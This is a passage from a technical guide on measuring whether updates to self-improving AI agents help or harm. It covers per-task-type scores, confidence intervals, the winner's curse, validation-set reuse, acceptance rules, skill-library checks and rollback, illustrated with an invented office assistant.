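The tester can summarise success by task type with the traffic-weighted mean, the balanced mean and three other numbers. The score of the worst type shows where the agent is weakest. The share of types that improved shows how widely a gain extends. A mean that leaves out one type shows whether the gain depends on that type.

For the last number, let D be the change in the traffic-weighted mean, pⱼ the share of type j and dⱼ the change on that type. The change without type j is

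D₋ⱼ = (D − pⱼdⱼ) / (1 − pⱼ)

The GPT-5-mini results for ReasoningBank in the usual order show how much these summaries can differ. WebArena weights each kind of work by its number of tasks, which stands in for traffic here.

| Kind of work | Tasks | No memory | ReasoningBank | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Online shopping | 187 | 45.8% | 52.8% | +7.0 |
| Shop administration | 182 | 62.6% | 60.6% | −2.0 |
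| GitLab | 180 | 53.9% | 59.3% | +5.4 |
| Maps | 109 | 53.2% | 48.6% | −4.6 |
| Reddit | 106 | 69.5% | 71.1% | +1.6 |
| Several sites at once | 48 | 34.0% | 27.8% | −6.2 |

The task-weighted mean rose by 1.5 points, but the balanced mean by only 0.2. Three of the six task types improved, and without online shopping the task-weighted gain disappears. Tasks across several sites were the worst and rarest type, and their score fell the most. With six runs instead of three, success on these tasks was still lower with memory (28.1 percent) than without it (34.0 percent), so one bad run does not explain the fall.

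Each summary also has a weakness. Traffic weighting can be legitimate, but it can hide losses on rare types (see the discussion of overfitting). The share of improved types counts a gain of 0.1 points the same as a gain of 20. The worst type's score is the lowest of several noisy results, so it tends to understate that type's true performance. It can also stay level while another type falls steeply from a higher starting point, so the tester should report the largest fall as well.

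### A gain that came from one domain

Chen and colleagues report a case in which the average score and the scores for individual task types lead to different conclusions. Two agents, Codex and Adaptive Auto-Harness, each attempted 290 tasks in 24 streams with GPT-6.1 Terra. The tasks tested skills such as data processing, customer service and building interactive charts with the D3 software library. The table compares Evolving with Frozen.

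| Change from Frozen to Evolving | Codex | Adaptive Auto-Harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 290 tasks | +3.46 points | +7.65 points |
| The 50 D3 tasks | +28.10 points | +21.95 points |
| The other 240 tasks | −1.68 points | +4.67 points |
| Predicting survival on the Titanic (20 tasks) | −17.50 points | −2.50 points |
| Streams with a higher score | 10 of 24 | 15 of 24 |

The D3 tasks made up 17 percent of the total and added 4.8 points to Codex's average, more than its entire overall gain. Codex did better in 10 streams, worse in eight and the same in six. The large loss on the Titanic tasks lowered the average by only 1.2 points because there were just 20 of them.

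The evidence for Adaptive Auto-Harness is stronger, since its gain remains when D3 is excluded and its score rose in 15 of 24 streams. It still isn't conclusive, because if each stream were equally likely to go up or down, 15 or more would go up about 15 percent of the time. Prime Agent's result on the tasks about facts and rules is much harder to attribute to luck, because its score rose by 22.95 points on average and in 19 of 20 streams. On the 290 skill tasks, however, it did better in eight streams and worse in 13.

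It is also unclear whether Codex updated itself. Chen and colleagues describe update procedures for Hermes, Prime Agent and Adaptive Auto-Harness, but not for Codex. Their check of saved state did not include Codex either, because it covered two other models and Codex ran only with GPT-6.1 Terra. The published evidence does not show that Codex's 3.46-point difference between two conditions came from learning.

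With the two models that Chen and colleagues checked, three agents had no active update procedure, so Evolving and Frozen should have been the same condition for them. Their scores still differed by between −3.90 and +7.72 points. Seven of the eight differences were positive, and the average was +3.3, about the same as Codex's gain. Hermes, which had an update procedure but no recorded updates, scored 13.85 points higher in one comparison. These tests used fewer tasks, so chance affected them more, but so many positive differences suggest that something else also favoured the Evolving runs.

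Chen and colleagues warn that they did not repeat the runs and could not certify that the budgets were equal. They describe the differences between runs but do not claim that updates caused them. A tester can copy their accidental check by running the frozen control twice under different labels. If the two results differ by 4 points, a 4-point gain for the updating copy is weak evidence that updating helped.

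The timing of the test also matters, because an average over a whole stream includes tasks from before the agent had learned much. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, Adaptive Auto-Harness gained 1.23 points over all 144 skill tasks but 13.27 on the 30 tasks that tested each skill at the end. ZCode, an agent with no active update procedure, gained 5.95 points overall with GLM-5.3 but lost 0.18 on the final tasks. For the office assistant, the tester should therefore compare saved versions on fixed dates instead of averaging scores over the quarter.

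### What happens to earlier skills

Backward transfer measures how later learning changes performance on earlier tasks. Suppose an agent learns in T stages, each with its own group of tasks, and Rᵢⱼ is its success on group j after stage i. The usual formula is

BWT = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ (Rₜᵢ − Rᵢᵢ), with t = T and the sum running from i = 1 to T − 1

Backward transfer is the average change in the agent's score on each earlier group, from just after it learned that group to the end. Suppose the office assistant practises documents, then spreadsheets, then travel. Its success rate falls from 84 to 80 percent on documents and from 66 to 60 percent on spreadsheets, so backward transfer is (−4 − 6) / 2, or −5 percentage points. Travel doesn't count because nothing came after it.

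Live requests don't arrive in stages, so the tester has to compare the current version with a fixed earlier one. The tester should choose that version in advance, because comparing each task type's current score with its best so far would make most types appear to have declined. The best of several scores is usually due partly to luck.

*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses backward transfer to show that an agent can lose abilities without updating itself. The benchmark gives an agent more tools, written skills or specialist agents at each stage, starting with those that most tasks need and ending with rare ones, and then repeats the earlier tasks. In this part of the experiment, the model stays the same and the agent saves nothing between stages, so the additions are the only planned change.

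The largest fall was 5.3 percent with added tools, 4.0 percent with added skills, and 34.7 percent with a growing pool of specialist agents. The 34.7 percent fall occurred when Codex led the other agents and had to delegate all work that required tools.

These figures are relative to the earlier scores, so the last one means the score fell by about a third, not by 34.7 percentage points. It is also a weak basis for estimating the size of the effect, because with the full pool Codex passed only 4.2 percent of the 63 tasks in that test. That is between two and three tasks, so a change on one task could account for much of the fall.

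The way agents delegated supports the idea that a larger pool of specialists can do harm. On a separate set of enterprise tasks, Ke and colleagues compared tasks the lead agent still solved with tasks it could no longer solve. On the tasks it could no longer solve, it had more often stopped calling specialists that had helped it succeed before. Calls to irrelevant new specialists were not the main cause of these failures.

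The office assistant's frozen control must therefore receive every new tool that the live assistant receives. Suppose the owner adds an expense system halfway through the quarter. If only the live assistant has it, the tester may blame an update for errors that the longer list of tools caused. Running the frozen control with and without the new tool would measure that effect directly.

Backward transfer is not enough by itself, because an agent that never changes scores zero. Backward transfer can even be positive when the agent does poorly on new tasks. In the tool experiments, two improvement methods, GEPA and Meta-Harness, had positive backward transfer. But on one of the two sets of tasks, their forward transfer, which measures performance on newly introduced tasks, was −28.5 and −11.1 percent, respectively. A report on the office assistant should therefore show results for old and new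 task types separately.

### Intervals for small task types

A success rate from a small sample needs an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it. The simplest formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it fails near 0 and 100 percent. If the assistant passes all 15 tasks of one type, that formula gives an interval from 100 to 100 percent, as though no failure were possible.

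The Wilson interval avoids this. For a success rate s on n tasks, with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is

[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 15 passes out of 15, the interval runs from about 80 to 100 percent. For 40 passes out of 100 travel tasks, it runs from 31 to 50 percent.

Comparing two such intervals loses the precision gained by giving both copies the same tasks. Let b be the share of all n tasks that only the frozen control passes, and c the share that only the updating copy passes. The change and its approximate interval are

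(c − b) ± 1.96√[(b + c − (c − b)²) / n]

Suppose the updating copy breaks 16 of the 100 travel tasks and fixes three. The change is −13 points, with an interval from −21 to −5. If each copy had attempted a different random sample of 100 tasks and achieved the same success rates, the interval would run from −26 to 0, and the tester could barely distinguish the fall from chance.

When each copy attempts every task several times, the tester should average the attempts on each task. The width of the interval then depends on how much the difference between the two copies' averages varies from task to task. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks make each task's average more precise, but they do not equal 500 separate tasks. For the same reason, the tester should treat tasks from one template as a group when calculating the interval.

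### Borrowing strength from other types

Even with paired tasks, rare types often have wide intervals. Partial pooling narrows them by using results from the other types. It assumes that an update affects different types in somewhat similar ways, and moves each type's measured change towards the average:

pooled change on type k = wₖdₖ + (1 − wₖ)d̄, where wₖ = τ² / (τ² + SEₖ²)

Here dₖ is the measured change on type k, and d̄ is the average change across types. SEₖ is the standard error of dₖ, and τ is the standard deviation of the true changes across types. The noisier the measurement for a type, the more its estimate moves toward the average.

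This usually reduces the total error across all the types, because extreme results from small samples are often partly due to luck. It also helps the owner decide which of 30 rare types to investigate first.

However, pooling can hide a real failure in one task type. Suppose the average change is −1.2 points and τ is about 6.5. With 100 travel tasks, the standard error for travel is 4.2 points, and pooling shrinks a measured fall of 13 points to 9.5. With only 15 travel tasks, the standard error would be 10.7 points, and pooling would shrink the same fall to 4.3. If an update had broken the connection to the airline's booking site, the results for meetings and email would be no reason to believe that travel was nearly unharmed.

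The tester should report the unpooled change next to the pooled one. The tester should also put task types that depend on different tools into separate pools, because a fault in one tool affects only the types that use it. Estimating τ requires many types, and an estimate from five is little better than a guess.

### A score table for the office assistant

The tables below show the full results for the invented office assistant after one quarter. The frozen control and the updating copy each attempted the same 100 tasks of each type once, with equal budgets. "Broken" counts tasks that only the frozen control passed, and "fixed" counts those that only the updating copy passed.

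| Task type | Frozen | Updating | Broken | Fixed | Change in points (95% interval) | Pooled change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Meetings | 90% | 96% | 1 | 7 | +6 (+0.6 to +11.4) | +4.9 |
| Email | 80% | 83% | 4 | 7 | +3 (−3.5 to +9.5) | +2.1 |
| Documents | 80% | 81% | 5 | 6 | +1 (−5.5 to +7.5) | +0.5 |
| Spreadsheets | 60% | 57% | 9 | 6 | −3 (−10.6 to +4.6) | −2.5 |
| Travel | 40% | 27% | 16 | 3 | −13 (−21.2 to −4.8) | −9.5 |

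| Summary | Frozen | Updating | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic-weighted mean | 83.8% | 87.6% | +3.8 (+0.2 to +7.4) |
| Traffic-weighted mean without meetings | 74.5% | 75.0% | +0.5 (−3.5 to +4.4) |
| Balanced mean | 70.0% | 68.8% | −1.2 (−4.3 to +1.9) |
| Worst type (travel) | 40% | 27% | −13 (−21.2 to −4.8) |
| Types that improved | – | 3 of 5 | – |

The traffic-weighted mean rose, but almost all of the gain came from meetings. The balanced mean fell slightly, and its interval includes zero, so that result alone would not have been cause for concern. Travel is the clearest warning, since even the optimistic end of its interval is a loss of nearly 5 points. An owner who tracks many task types will see some intervals like this by chance, so the rule for accepting updates has to allow for false alarms.

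Travel also accounts for the fall in the balanced mean, which would have risen by 1.75 points without it. Travel still belongs in the mean because the owner can use its score to find the problem, starting with the 16 broken tasks. If most of them fail at the same step, such as choosing a fare, one update is probably responsible.

The spreadsheet result is compatible with anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 4. Reliably detecting a true fall of 3 points would take about 1,300 tasks if the copies kept disagreeing this often. Reading the nine broken spreadsheet tasks would take an afternoon and might reveal a fault that the score can't confirm.

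## Deciding which updates to keep

Once the office assistant's owner has scores for each task type, they need an acceptance rule to decide which version to keep. The best score usually overstates how well that version performs, which is a problem for the obvious rule of keeping whichever version scored best.

### The winner's curse

Suppose ten candidate versions all have a true success rate of 60 percent, and the tester scores each on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner looks about 7.5 points better than it is. This bias, known as the winner's curse, arises because choosing the highest score favours the luckiest version.

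Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model one round of a loop in these terms:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The shared error arises because every candidate faces the same tasks and the same current version. If the current version was unlucky on those tasks, all candidates look better by the same amount, so this error doesn't affect which one wins. The candidates' own errors do. On a fresh set of tasks, the winner's gain is overstated on average by

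(1 − h²) × κ × √(s² + e²), where h² = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains, e is the standard deviation of their own errors, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates (1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten). Ten equally good candidates have s = 0, which gives the 7.5 points above. If their true gains also had a standard deviation of 4.9 points, the winner would lead the average candidate by 10.7 points, and half of that lead would be real.

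Keeping only apparent gains adds to the bias when most updates are harmful. An update that lowers true success by 5 points, measured with a standard error of 5, looks like an improvement 16 percent of the time. When it does, its average measured gain is 2.6 points.

Hu and Tang tested the model on small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving maths problems (GSM8K). Every round produced four rewrites and used the same selection tasks. They also scored versions on 600 held-out questions. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 percent of proposals improved on the version they would replace, depending on the setting. In a pre-registered study with 16 selection tasks, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on the held-out questions. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to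 5 points.

The table shows average gains, in percentage points, when a newer Qwen model started from an instruction that already worked well. GEPA is an established prompt optimiser.

| Method and task | Reported, 16 tasks | Held-out, 16 tasks | Reported, 256 tasks | Held-out, 256 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-rewriting loop, TREC | +12.5 | −2.2 | +5.4 | +4.3 |
| Self-rewriting loop, Banking77 | +14.1 | 0.0 | +3.3 | +1.8 |
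| GEPA, TREC | +25.0 | +1.6 | +3.0 | +0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | +25.0 | +4.1 | +3.7 | +1.9 |

An update accepted because of a lucky validation score can also block later improvements. If the current version has a true success rate of 60 percent but scored 68 percent on the validation set, a candidate with a true rate of 64 percent will usually score lower. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Later accepted updates overstated their gains less than the model predicts for fresh tasks, which is consistent with lock-in, but the experiments don't show how many real improvements it blocked.

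They recommend reporting a held-out gain with its standard error. Scoring the original and current versions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is too large to confirm a gain of 3 points, and if the 64 tasks were spread over many types, the owner would learn very little about any one type.

### How a validation set wears out

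Even if the self-improvement loop has no direct access to the validation tasks, each decision to keep or reject an update gives it some information about which changes improve scores on them. After hundreds of decisions, the agent may perform better on those tasks than on new requests.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied this decision in small agents that rewrote their own prompts, using 40 tasks for validation and another 120 to audit the decisions. In runs with no large improvement to find, a rule that accepted any gain kept 13 to 21 changes per run on school mathematics. The audit found no benefit from 72 to 100 percent of them. The smallest agent lost 4.9 points, but Hu and Tang saw a comparable loss only in their exploratory runs, not in their pre-registered ones. The evidence that this rule keeps needless changes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes lasting damage.

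Organisers of machine-learning competitions had the same problem with teams that submitted repeatedly to one leaderboard. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so teams learn nothing from small lucky gains. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of tasks needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly in proportion to M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts, so halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many tasks. Running several improvement loops on one validation set is like giving a team several accounts.

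The reusable holdout, another remedy, compares each result with the corresponding result on the training data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm for it called Thresholdout. Applied to an agent, it would work as follows:

1. The tester measures an update on both the search set and the validation set.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the loop receives only the search-set result.
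3. If they differ by more, the loop receives the validation result with noise added, and the tester deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the validation set gives no more answers.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. Doubling the validation set would allow about four times as many updates that overfit the search set. With only 100 travel tasks, the formal guarantees are probably too loose to be useful, but the tester should still tell the loop only whether an update passed, limit the number of attempts, and replace validation tasks regularly.

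### Three rules applied to the office assistant

The update in the earlier example raises the meetings score by 4 points and lowers the spreadsheet and travel scores by 25 points each. Suppose the validation set has 100 tasks of each type.

| Task type | Broken | Fixed | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meetings | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Email | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Documents | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Spreadsheets | 27 | 2 | −25 |
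| Travel | 26 | 1 | −25 |

A rule that accepts any gain in the traffic-weighted mean keeps this update, because the mean rises by 0.4 points. In the Gomoku study by Ban and colleagues, the misleading score rose from 150.4 for the first accepted version to 312.6 for the last.

A stricter rule requires the gain to exceed the noise. The standard error of the traffic-weighted change is

√[Σₖ pₖ²(bₖ + cₖ − dₖ²) / nₖ]

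where pₖ is a type's share of requests, bₖ and cₖ are the shares of its nₖ tasks that the update breaks and fixes, and dₖ is the change. For this update, the standard error is 1.6 points. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires a gain of at least 1.64 standard errors, or 2.6 points, so the update fails.

The update fails only because its 0.4-point gain is small. With about 4,200 tasks of each type, the same gain would pass, because there would be enough data to confirm that the average had risen. The assistant's changes over the whole quarter would pass even with 100 tasks per type, despite the 13-point fall on travel.

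Another condition solves this: no task type may fall by more than a set margin, such as 5 points.

| Acceptance rule | Update that adds 4 points on meetings | The quarter's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Any gain in the traffic-weighted mean | Keep | Keep |
| Gain beyond the noise | Reject | Keep |
| Gain beyond the noise, and no type down by more than 5 points | Reject | Reject |

The margin must apply to the total drop in score since a fixed reference version. If the tester compares each version only with the one before it, five successive updates could each lower the travel score by 4 points and still pass.

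The owner also has to decide whether to reject an update only when measured performance falls by more than a set amount, or to keep it only when there is strong evidence that performance has not fallen that much. Suppose an update changes the results on 19 percent of travel tasks, the same share as in the quarterly comparison, but leaves the true success rate on travel unchanged. In a test of 100 travel tasks, it would still show a fall of more than 5 points about 13 percent of the time. If the owner instead requires 95 percent confidence that the rate has not fallen by 5 points, this harmless update would pass only about 31 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would take about 470 travel tasks. The stricter standard suits payments and other actions that are difficult to reverse, while the first rule is more practical for ordinary work.

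### Tests based on wins and regressions

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, replace the average with a count of individual tasks. They run the current version and the candidate on the same validation tasks, and call each fixed task a win and each broken task a regression. If w is the number of wins, ℓ the number of regressions and n the number of tasks the current version solves, SAGE keeps an update only if

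w − λℓ > 0, p < α and ℓ / n ≤ τ

The penalty λ ensures that a regression counts at least as much as a win. The p-value is the probability of getting at least this many wins by chance if the update had no net benefit under that penalty. The last condition caps the share of solved tasks that an update may break. With λ = 1, eight wins and no regressions give a p-value of 0.4 percent, while five wins and three regressions give 36 percent.

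The study tested the same proposer, SkillOpt, with its usual acceptance rule and with SAGE, on five benchmarks and four models. SAGE lowered the regression rate in 19 of 20 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. On OfficeQA with DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 42.8 percent to zero. Final scores rose in all 20 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. Of that gain, 6.2 points came from comparing individual tasks and 2.5 from adding the statistical test.

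The consistency across models is encouraging, but the results table gives no confidence intervals. Some of the largest gains were on LiveMath, where a paired test cannot distinguish mathematical skill from use of the benchmark's answer clue.

SAGE also treats all tasks alike, so it can miss damage to a rare type. In a validation set of 500 tasks drawn in proportion to traffic, the quarter's changes to the office assistant would produce about 34 wins and 15 regressions. With λ = 1, the p-value would be 0.5 percent and the assistant would have lost only 3.5 percent of its solved tasks, so the changes would pass with a cap of 5 percent, despite the loss on travel. Applying SAGE to each task type separately would show that travel was the problem, whereas doubling the penalty would only reject the changes.

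PACE uses a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half of the current total on the candidate each time its result differs from the current version's. A win multiplies the total by 1.5, and a regression multiplies it by 0.5. At a 5 percent error level, the tester keeps the candidate once the total reaches 20. Eight wins in a row from the start are enough to reach it. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent, however long the test continues.

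In an experiment with one known improvement among noisy proposals, PACE kept only that improvement. A rule that accepted any gain also found it, but 30 to 42 percent of the changes it kept brought no benefit. When the available improvement was smaller, PACE achieved 14 of a possible 18 points.

These guarantees cover only one fixed comparison, not a whole run. If a loop makes 100 useless proposals and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, it will keep about five of them. Hu and Tang add that choosing the best of several candidates before testing, or reusing tasks between rounds, invalidates even the guarantee for one comparison.

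Strict tests did not improve the results of complete runs in their experiments. With 16 validation tasks, runs that used a paired test at the 5 percent level finished 7.4 and 12.3 points below the simple rule on TREC for two models. A rule based on estimates from pilot runs also failed to beat the simple rule, as did one that confirmed each winner on the other half of the validation set. The small size of the set probably explains much of this. An update with no regressions must win on at least five of the 16 tasks to pass the paired test, which is a measured gain of 31 points. A strict rule is useful only when the test has enough tasks to detect the improvements the proposer can find.

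### Whether a validation gate can make an agent worse

Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, argue that a self-evolution loop cannot do worse than leaving the agent unchanged if it accepts a change only when validation performance improves. Their system, RSEA, rewrites its strategy, skills and procedures after each round. A rewrite that scores at least as well as the working version can become the starting point for the next round. RSEA also keeps the best-scoring version so far, beginning with the unmodified agent, and replaces it only when a candidate scores strictly higher. This is the version it returns at the end.

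If the scores are exact, the claim holds, because every replacement has a higher true average than the version before it and the final average cannot be below the starting one. Noisy scores break this guarantee because a worse version can score higher by chance. Suppose the original agent has a true success rate of 65 percent and a rewrite has one of 60 percent. With 15 validation tasks and independent results, the rewrite scores strictly higher about 32 percent of the time. RSEA had only 30 household tasks for both practice and validation in ALFWorld. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate does not guarantee safety on new tasks when the validation set is small.

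RSEA's test results are consistent with that limit. On the customer service benchmark τ-bench, validation success rose from 20 to 36 percent, but RSEA solved 40.0 percent of the test tasks, compared with 41.7 percent for the unmodified agent. On GAIA, RSEA solved 13.3 percent and the unmodified agent 16.7 percent. Each gap is a single task, too small to show that RSEA did harm, but a validation gain did not prevent a slightly lower test score.

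Even if the scores were exact, an update that raises the average could still make the agent worse at some types of task. RSEA raised overall success on ALFWorld from 64.6 to 69.3 percent, but success on cleaning tasks fell from 80.0 to 73.5 percent.

The evidence that the gate improved performance is mixed. Without separate validation tasks, RSEA scored 100 percent on its practice tasks and 66.7 percent on the test. With the gate, its test score was only slightly higher, at 67.3 percent. The gate mainly prevented a misleading report of progress. On the online shopping benchmark WebShop, it rejected every rewrite, while an ungated method called Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 0.136, compared with 0.429 for the unmodified agent. But Agent Workflow Memory, also ungated, had the highest scores on WebShop and τ-bench. Zhao and colleagues, who studied learning from failures, found that SkillOpt's held-out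 scores fluctuated less than those of two other systems, and they suggest that its validation step may be the reason.

### Keeping several specialists

*GEPA* (2025) uses Pareto selection to choose which version to modify next. It finds the versions that have the best score so far, alone or tied, on at least one validation task, removes redundant ones, and picks one of the rest. A version that leads or ties on six tasks is twice as likely to be picked as one that leads or ties on three. The paper uses this method because working only from the version with the best average can trap the search in one approach.

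A version of the assistant that is poor at meetings but best at rebooking travel can therefore be kept for further work. Traffic still affects selection, though. If there are 60 validation tasks for meetings and three for travel, a version that leads on all the meeting tasks is 20 times as likely to be picked as one that leads on all the travel tasks. Using the same number of tasks for each type would correct this. Noise can also make a version look like a specialist when it isn't, since one lucky pass on a hard task may be enough to keep it in the selection.

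GEPA uses Pareto selection to choose which version to modify, not which one to give users. *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains that a modified version must first pass a comparison with its parent on a small batch of tasks before GEPA scores it on the whole validation set. At the end, GEPA returns the version with the highest average score. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) also separates GEPA's selection step from the validation step that filters improvements. To benefit from a travel specialist, the office assistant's owner would have to deploy it alongside the main version and route travel requests to it, or combine the two versions' skills and test the result.

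### Checking skills before they enter the library

An agent can check each new skill before storing it, as well as testing complete versions. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, use a series of checks on skills for command-line work:

1. A program checks that the skill has the required format.
2. The agent attempts 14 validation tasks with and without the skill, which must not lower the overall success rate.
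3. A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice.
4. The system builds the active library one skill at a time, adding a skill only if the combination improves the validation score.

The last check is necessary because two skills can be harmless on their own but contain conflicting instructions. Leaving out this check lowered the final score by 8 points, and leaving out the comparison on validation tasks lowered it by 10.

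Over five rounds, the agent that stored every skill rose from 48 to 62 percent and then fell to 50 percent, with 179 skills. The agent with the checks rose to 72 percent with 37 skills. These scores come from the 50 tasks that had supplied the skills, and the confidence intervals were about 30 points wide. On 200 tasks from another command-line benchmark, the agent scored 69.0 percent with the checked library and 65.5 percent with the unchecked one, a much smaller advantage. Fourteen validation tasks are too few to represent many rare task types.

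Results from two other systems also support checking skills. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), admitting unfiltered skills lowered performance by 24 points compared with running the code and having a stronger model review it. *Skill-V* succeeded on 78.6 percent of tasks without its library and 95.3 percent with it. Adding new skills without correcting existing ones did not achieve the same result.

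For the office assistant, the comparison in the second check should include tasks that the new skill isn't meant for. A scheduling skill, for example, may make the assistant worse at travel requests if it appears in the prompt for them.

### The price of testing every type

Protecting every task type means running many tests. If an update changes nothing, and the tester checks 20 types at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

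1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent

This assumes the tests are independent. If their results tend to rise and fall together, the chance of at least one false alarm is lower, but there is still an average of one false alarm per update. An owner who rejects an update after any alarm would reject most harmless updates.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests, so each task type is tested at the 0.25 percent level. This lowers the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5 percent, but the tests miss more real harm. The table assumes that every type has a standard error of 4.2 points, which is the figure for travel in the quarterly comparison.

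| True fall on one type | Chance of detection at 5 percent | Chance with Bonferroni |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 points | 32% | 5% |
| 10 points | 77% | 34% |
| 13 points | 93% | 61% |
| 20 points | over 99% | 97% |

Keeping an 80 percent chance of detecting a given fall would take about 2.2 times as many tasks per type.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The tester sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.25 percent, the second with 0.5 percent, and so on, then finds the last one that falls below its threshold. The task type with that p-value and all those before it count as damaged. If four types have p-values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 percent and the rest have large ones, this procedure flags all four, while Bonferroni flags only the first.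 Benjamini–Hochberg has little advantage when an update damages a single type.

In a test for gains, correcting for false discoveries can block good updates. ZayxShawn found that one such method, applied over a stream of updates, sometimes rejected the only real improvement. In a test for harm, the same correction lets damaging updates through, so an owner should not take a correction chosen for one kind of test and use it for the other.

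A second test often works better than one very strict test. The tester checks every type at the 5 percent level, then gives both versions 100 fresh tasks for each type flagged. If an alarm counts only when the second test confirms it, the overall chance of a false alarm is again about 5 percent. The chance of catching a 13-point fall is 0.93 × 0.93, or about 86 percent, compared with 61 percent under Bonferroni. A harmless update would need about 100 extra tasks on average. The extra tasks must be new to the loop, or some of the chance error in the first test will carry over to the second.

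### Rerunning tasks the agent has already solved

A check that takes less compute is to rerun tasks that the agent used to solve and count the failures. This can show exactly what broke, but some tasks will almost certainly fail by chance. If an agent has a 40 percent chance of solving each travel task and solved 40 of 100, it will solve only about 16 of those 40 again, even if it hasn't changed. The tester should therefore rerun the frozen control on the same tasks and compare the results.

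Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested an unchanged model twice on 200 mathematics problems. With one answer per problem, the model appeared to get worse at nine problems and better at six, even though its settings were meant to remove random variation. Much of the variation came from processing several requests together. In a separate comparison, handling requests one at a time reduced the number of changed results from 16 to four.

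The researchers then drew 128 answers per problem and counted a solved problem as lost only if its success rate fell below 41 percent, and an unsolved one as gained only if its rate reached 59 percent. The unchanged model now showed one loss and no gains. On 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, trained models lost between 88 and 106, while the unchanged model lost eight, so most of the trained models' losses were real.

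An office assistant cannot run every task 128 times, but it could make five attempts at each of a few important tasks. These need to cover every task type, because the multi-benchmark harness study reran solved tasks and still missed a category that its update had broken. Rerunning solved tasks also doesn't measure performance on tasks the agent has never completed.

### Trial release and rollback

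After an update passes these tests, the owner can give it to a few users first. A trial can reveal problems that the test environment doesn't reproduce, such as a missing permission or a confusing reply. But it is a poor way to measure performance on rare types of request. If the office sends 200 requests a day and a tenth of the users try the update for ten working days, the trial will include only about six travel requests.

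The trial should include people who make rare requests, such as staff who travel often. For costly actions, the new version can prepare a booking without placing it while the old version handles the request. The owner can then compare the two without risking a wrong purchase by the new version.

The owner also needs a way to undo an update that passed every check, and deleting the bad skill may not be enough. When Shang and colleagues removed eight harmful skills from their unchecked library, the agent recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points it had lost since its peak, because some of the faulty advice had carried over into later skills. In one case, a skill for resolving conflicts between versions of code had led to two more faulty skills. Removing all the affected later skills as well recovered 6.7 points. These figures are imprecise because the test had only 50 tasks, but they show why each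 skill needs a record of the skills that were in use when the agent wrote it.

Shang and colleagues conclude that the rest of the loss is irreversible, but their conclusion applies only to cleaning up the damaged library. Restoring a complete copy from the third round would bring back the version that scored 62 percent, but would lose everything useful the agent had learned since. The owner should save the weights, memory, skills and harness together before each update, and practise restoring them. Experience gathered by the faulty version should stay out of later updates until someone has checked it, or the restored agent may learn the same fault again. Rollback cannot undo actions such as booking a flight or sending an email, so the saved record must also list the actions that people need to correct.

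## Detecting when the requests have changed

A test set reflects what users asked an agent to do when the tester built the set. If those requests change later, an update can pass every test and still leave the agent worse at what users now ask for. This kind of distribution shift takes three forms, and each needs its own signals to detect it.

| Change | Example for the office assistant | Signals that can reveal it |
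|---|---|---|
| The mix of known types moves | Travel grows from 3 to 11 percent of requests | Type labels, embeddings |
| A new type appears | Staff begin asking for help with visa applications | Requests that fit no type, embeddings |
| The same request needs a different response | The finance team bans business-class fares | Fresh grading under the current rules, complaints, users' corrections |

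Request text cannot reveal a changed response. If x is a request and y is the correct response to it, then

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

A new mix or type of request changes P(x), the distribution of requests, whereas the ban on business-class fares changes only P(y | x), the distribution of correct responses to a given request. Staff still write "book my usual seat to Madrid", so a detector that reads only requests gets the same input before and after the ban, and more data won't help. Testing on the old held-out set won't reveal the change either, because business class is still correct in its answer key.

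Every method for detecting a change in requests also depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a model that reads chest X-rays and suddenly reports pneumonia in 5 percent of patients instead of 0.1 percent. An outbreak could explain the jump, but so could a change in the X-rays. Lipton and his colleagues point out that the problem can't be solved without an assumption that rules out one of these explanations.

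### Tests on the shares of each type

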